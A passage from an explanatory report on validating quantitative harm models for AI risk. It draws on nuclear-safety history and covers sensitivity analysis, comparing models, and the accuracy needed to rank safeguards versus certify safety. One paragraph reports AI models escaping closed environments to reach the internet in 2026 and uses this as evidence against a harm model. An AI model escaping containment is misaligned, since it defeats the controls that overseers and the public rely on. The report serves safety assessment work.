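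A single tsunami caused all three losses at Fukushima, so a defender of the study can argue that they count as one accident. If one accident is expected, the chance of three or more is 8%, which is too high to refute the study. The study also analysed American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. A critic can answer that analysing one reactor at a time leaves out events like a flood that disables several at once. After half a century, we still can't tell from the record whether the 1975 figure was about right or several times too low. AI developers have a much shorter record, and they change the design with every new model.

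Defenders can also point out that the study found small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break on which regulators had concentrated. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 involved both a small leak and mistakes by operators. This suggests that a model can identify the important causes even if its estimate of the overall probability is unreliable.

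*Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that the study was valuable despite its flaws, because reviewers could criticise its data and assumptions once these were explicit. Touzet and colleagues go further and credit risk modelling with part of the large safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. This is plausible, but those industries also improved their equipment, training and accident investigations over the same period, which makes the effects difficult to separate.

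Another way to test a method is to have several teams apply it to the same plant. European researchers did this with ammonia plants around 1990 and again about ten years later, and the teams' estimates of how often particular accidents would happen differed by orders of magnitude. The teams could have brought their estimates closer together by agreeing beforehand on which failure data and assumptions to use, but that would not have made the estimates more accurate.

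*Fixing the cracks in the crystal ball*, a 2014 paper by the safety researchers Andrew Rae, Rob Alexander and John McDermid, argues that there is insufficient evidence that quantitative risk assessment in general is fit for purpose. Defenders of the method often blame its failures on poor or misused assessments. Rae and colleagues reply that this defence helps only if people can reliably find the flaws in a particular assessment. One can doubt numerical risk estimates and still accept that tracing causes makes systems safer. McDermid, for example, is also a lead author of the 2025 paper that calls the modelling of faults and failures the science behind safety cases.

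### Tests that don't need a catastrophe

Modellers can find some flaws without waiting for a disaster. In a sensitivity analysis, they vary each input across its plausible range and see how much the result changes. Here is an invented model with a best guess of \$200 million a year:

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Yearly loss across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 10 to 1,000 | \$20 million to \$2 billion |
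| Chance of success | 4% | 2% to 6% | \$100 million to \$300 million |
| Harm per success | \$50 million | \$40 million to \$60 million | \$160 million to \$240 million |

If the limit is \$1 billion, the number of attempts is the only input that could push the loss above it on its own. The developer can therefore stop refining its capability tests, which inform the chance of success, and try to learn more about attackers. Jackson and colleagues similarly say that an error in an input matters less if the result hardly depends on that input. But the analysis assumes that the ranges and the structure of the model are correct. If attackers actually make 5,000 attempts a year, or if the model omits a pathway, the table won't show the error.

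Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the order of importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. If step 3 of an attack contributes most to the risk under both optimistic and pessimistic experts' estimates, a defender can concentrate on step 3 without settling who is right. The ranking could still be wrong, because all the experts could share the same mistake.

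Researchers can also check one component at a time, as Hong and colleagues did. This counts as a test only if the modeller writes down an estimate before seeing the result, and only then puts the result into the model. Even if each component has been checked, the combined estimate can still be wrong. If experiments measure each of three steps to within a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of eight. If the steps depend on one another, this adds an error that no test of a single step would reveal.

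The early steps of a catastrophe will often happen without the later ones, which makes them easier to check. Suppose a harm model gives a 1% chance per month that an AI model in a closed environment reaches the internet. If the months are independent, the chance of this happening in two or more months out of six is about 1 in 700. OpenAI's models reached the internet in both July and September 2026, so a developer in OpenAI's position using this harm model would have had strong grounds to discard the 1% estimate, even though no catastrophe followed. Passing the test would have been weaker evidence for the harm model, because a correct estimate of how often AI models escape doesn't show what they would do afterwards.

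Workshop participants also wanted modellers to keep a list of the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence for them. A modeller could then see which numbers to revise when a more capable AI model appears or someone documents a new kind of attack. The list would make people less likely to keep using a number after its assumptions stop holding, though it wouldn't validate the harm model.

### Comparing several models

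Modellers can also compare harm models that rest on different assumptions. Suppose two of them estimate the yearly loss from some kind of attack:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | \$20 million | \$900 million |
| Filter on the AI's answers | \$14 million | \$540 million |
| Identity checks on customers | \$8 million | \$270 million |

In both models, identity checks help more than a filter. The models' estimates of the loss without safeguards differ by a factor of 45. If the limit is \$100 million, the developer needs no safeguards under Model 1, but neither safeguard is enough under Model 2. The modellers can learn from this difference by tracing it to the assumption that causes it and looking for evidence on that point.

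Agreement between two models is little reassurance if they use the same benchmark, experts and list of attacks, because they will probably make the same errors. Jackson and colleagues compare the approach with weather forecasting, where forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted best. Forecasters can learn those weights from the new outcomes they see every day, but anyone combining models of an AI catastrophe has to choose them by judgement. In the example, equal weights would give a loss of \$460 million, a figure that neither model supports.

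### How much accuracy each use requires

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a harm model is valid without saying what it is for. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, similarly want whoever justifies a safety decision to identify the simplifications behind it and show that each is "true enough" for that decision.

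| Use | What the model has to get right | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure next | Which inputs are most uncertain | Sensitivity analysis |
| Ranking safeguards | The order of their effects | Agreement between independent models, and trials of the safeguards |
| Deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost | The rough size of the loss it prevents | Incident records, if the harm is common |
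| Certifying that risk is below a limit | An upper bound on the total, including missing pathways | For a rare catastrophe, no existing test |

A harm model can rank safeguards correctly even when its estimates are wrong, because many errors affect the safeguards equally. If a modeller underestimates the number of attackers by a factor of ten, the estimated benefits of a filter and of identity checks are both ten times too small, but their order stays the same. The ranking can change if an error affects one safeguard more than the other, for example if all the attackers the modeller missed have false identity papers.

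If identity checks cost \$50 million a year, they are not worth the money under Model 1, where they save \$12 million, and well worth it under Model 2, where they save \$630 million. A developer needs to know which model is closer to the truth, but a rough answer will do.

Certification is different because the errors don't cancel. To certify that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million, someone has to justify every factor and show that nothing important is missing. None of the tests above can do this. Jackson and colleagues reply to critics that risk models are meant to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, and don't have to predict the future perfectly. That is a good defence of using harm models to choose safeguards but a poor one of using them to certify safety, because certifying safety means claiming that the number is right, or at least not too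 low.

A scaling decision requires more accuracy than a ranking does. The developer may want to know how much more dangerous the next model would be than the present one. Some errors cancel here too. If the estimated number of attackers is ten times too low for both models, the ratio between their risks is still correct. This no longer holds if a better model attracts more attackers, as the cyber experts expected in several scenarios. The developer also has to forecast the new model's abilities.

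Even a correct ratio of the new risk to the old may not settle whether to train the next model. Suppose the present yearly risk is somewhere between 1 and 100 in a million, the tolerance is 50 in a million, and the next model would triple the risk. The new risk would then be between 3 and 300 in a million, so the developer would not know whether it is acceptable, or whether the present model already exceeds the tolerance.
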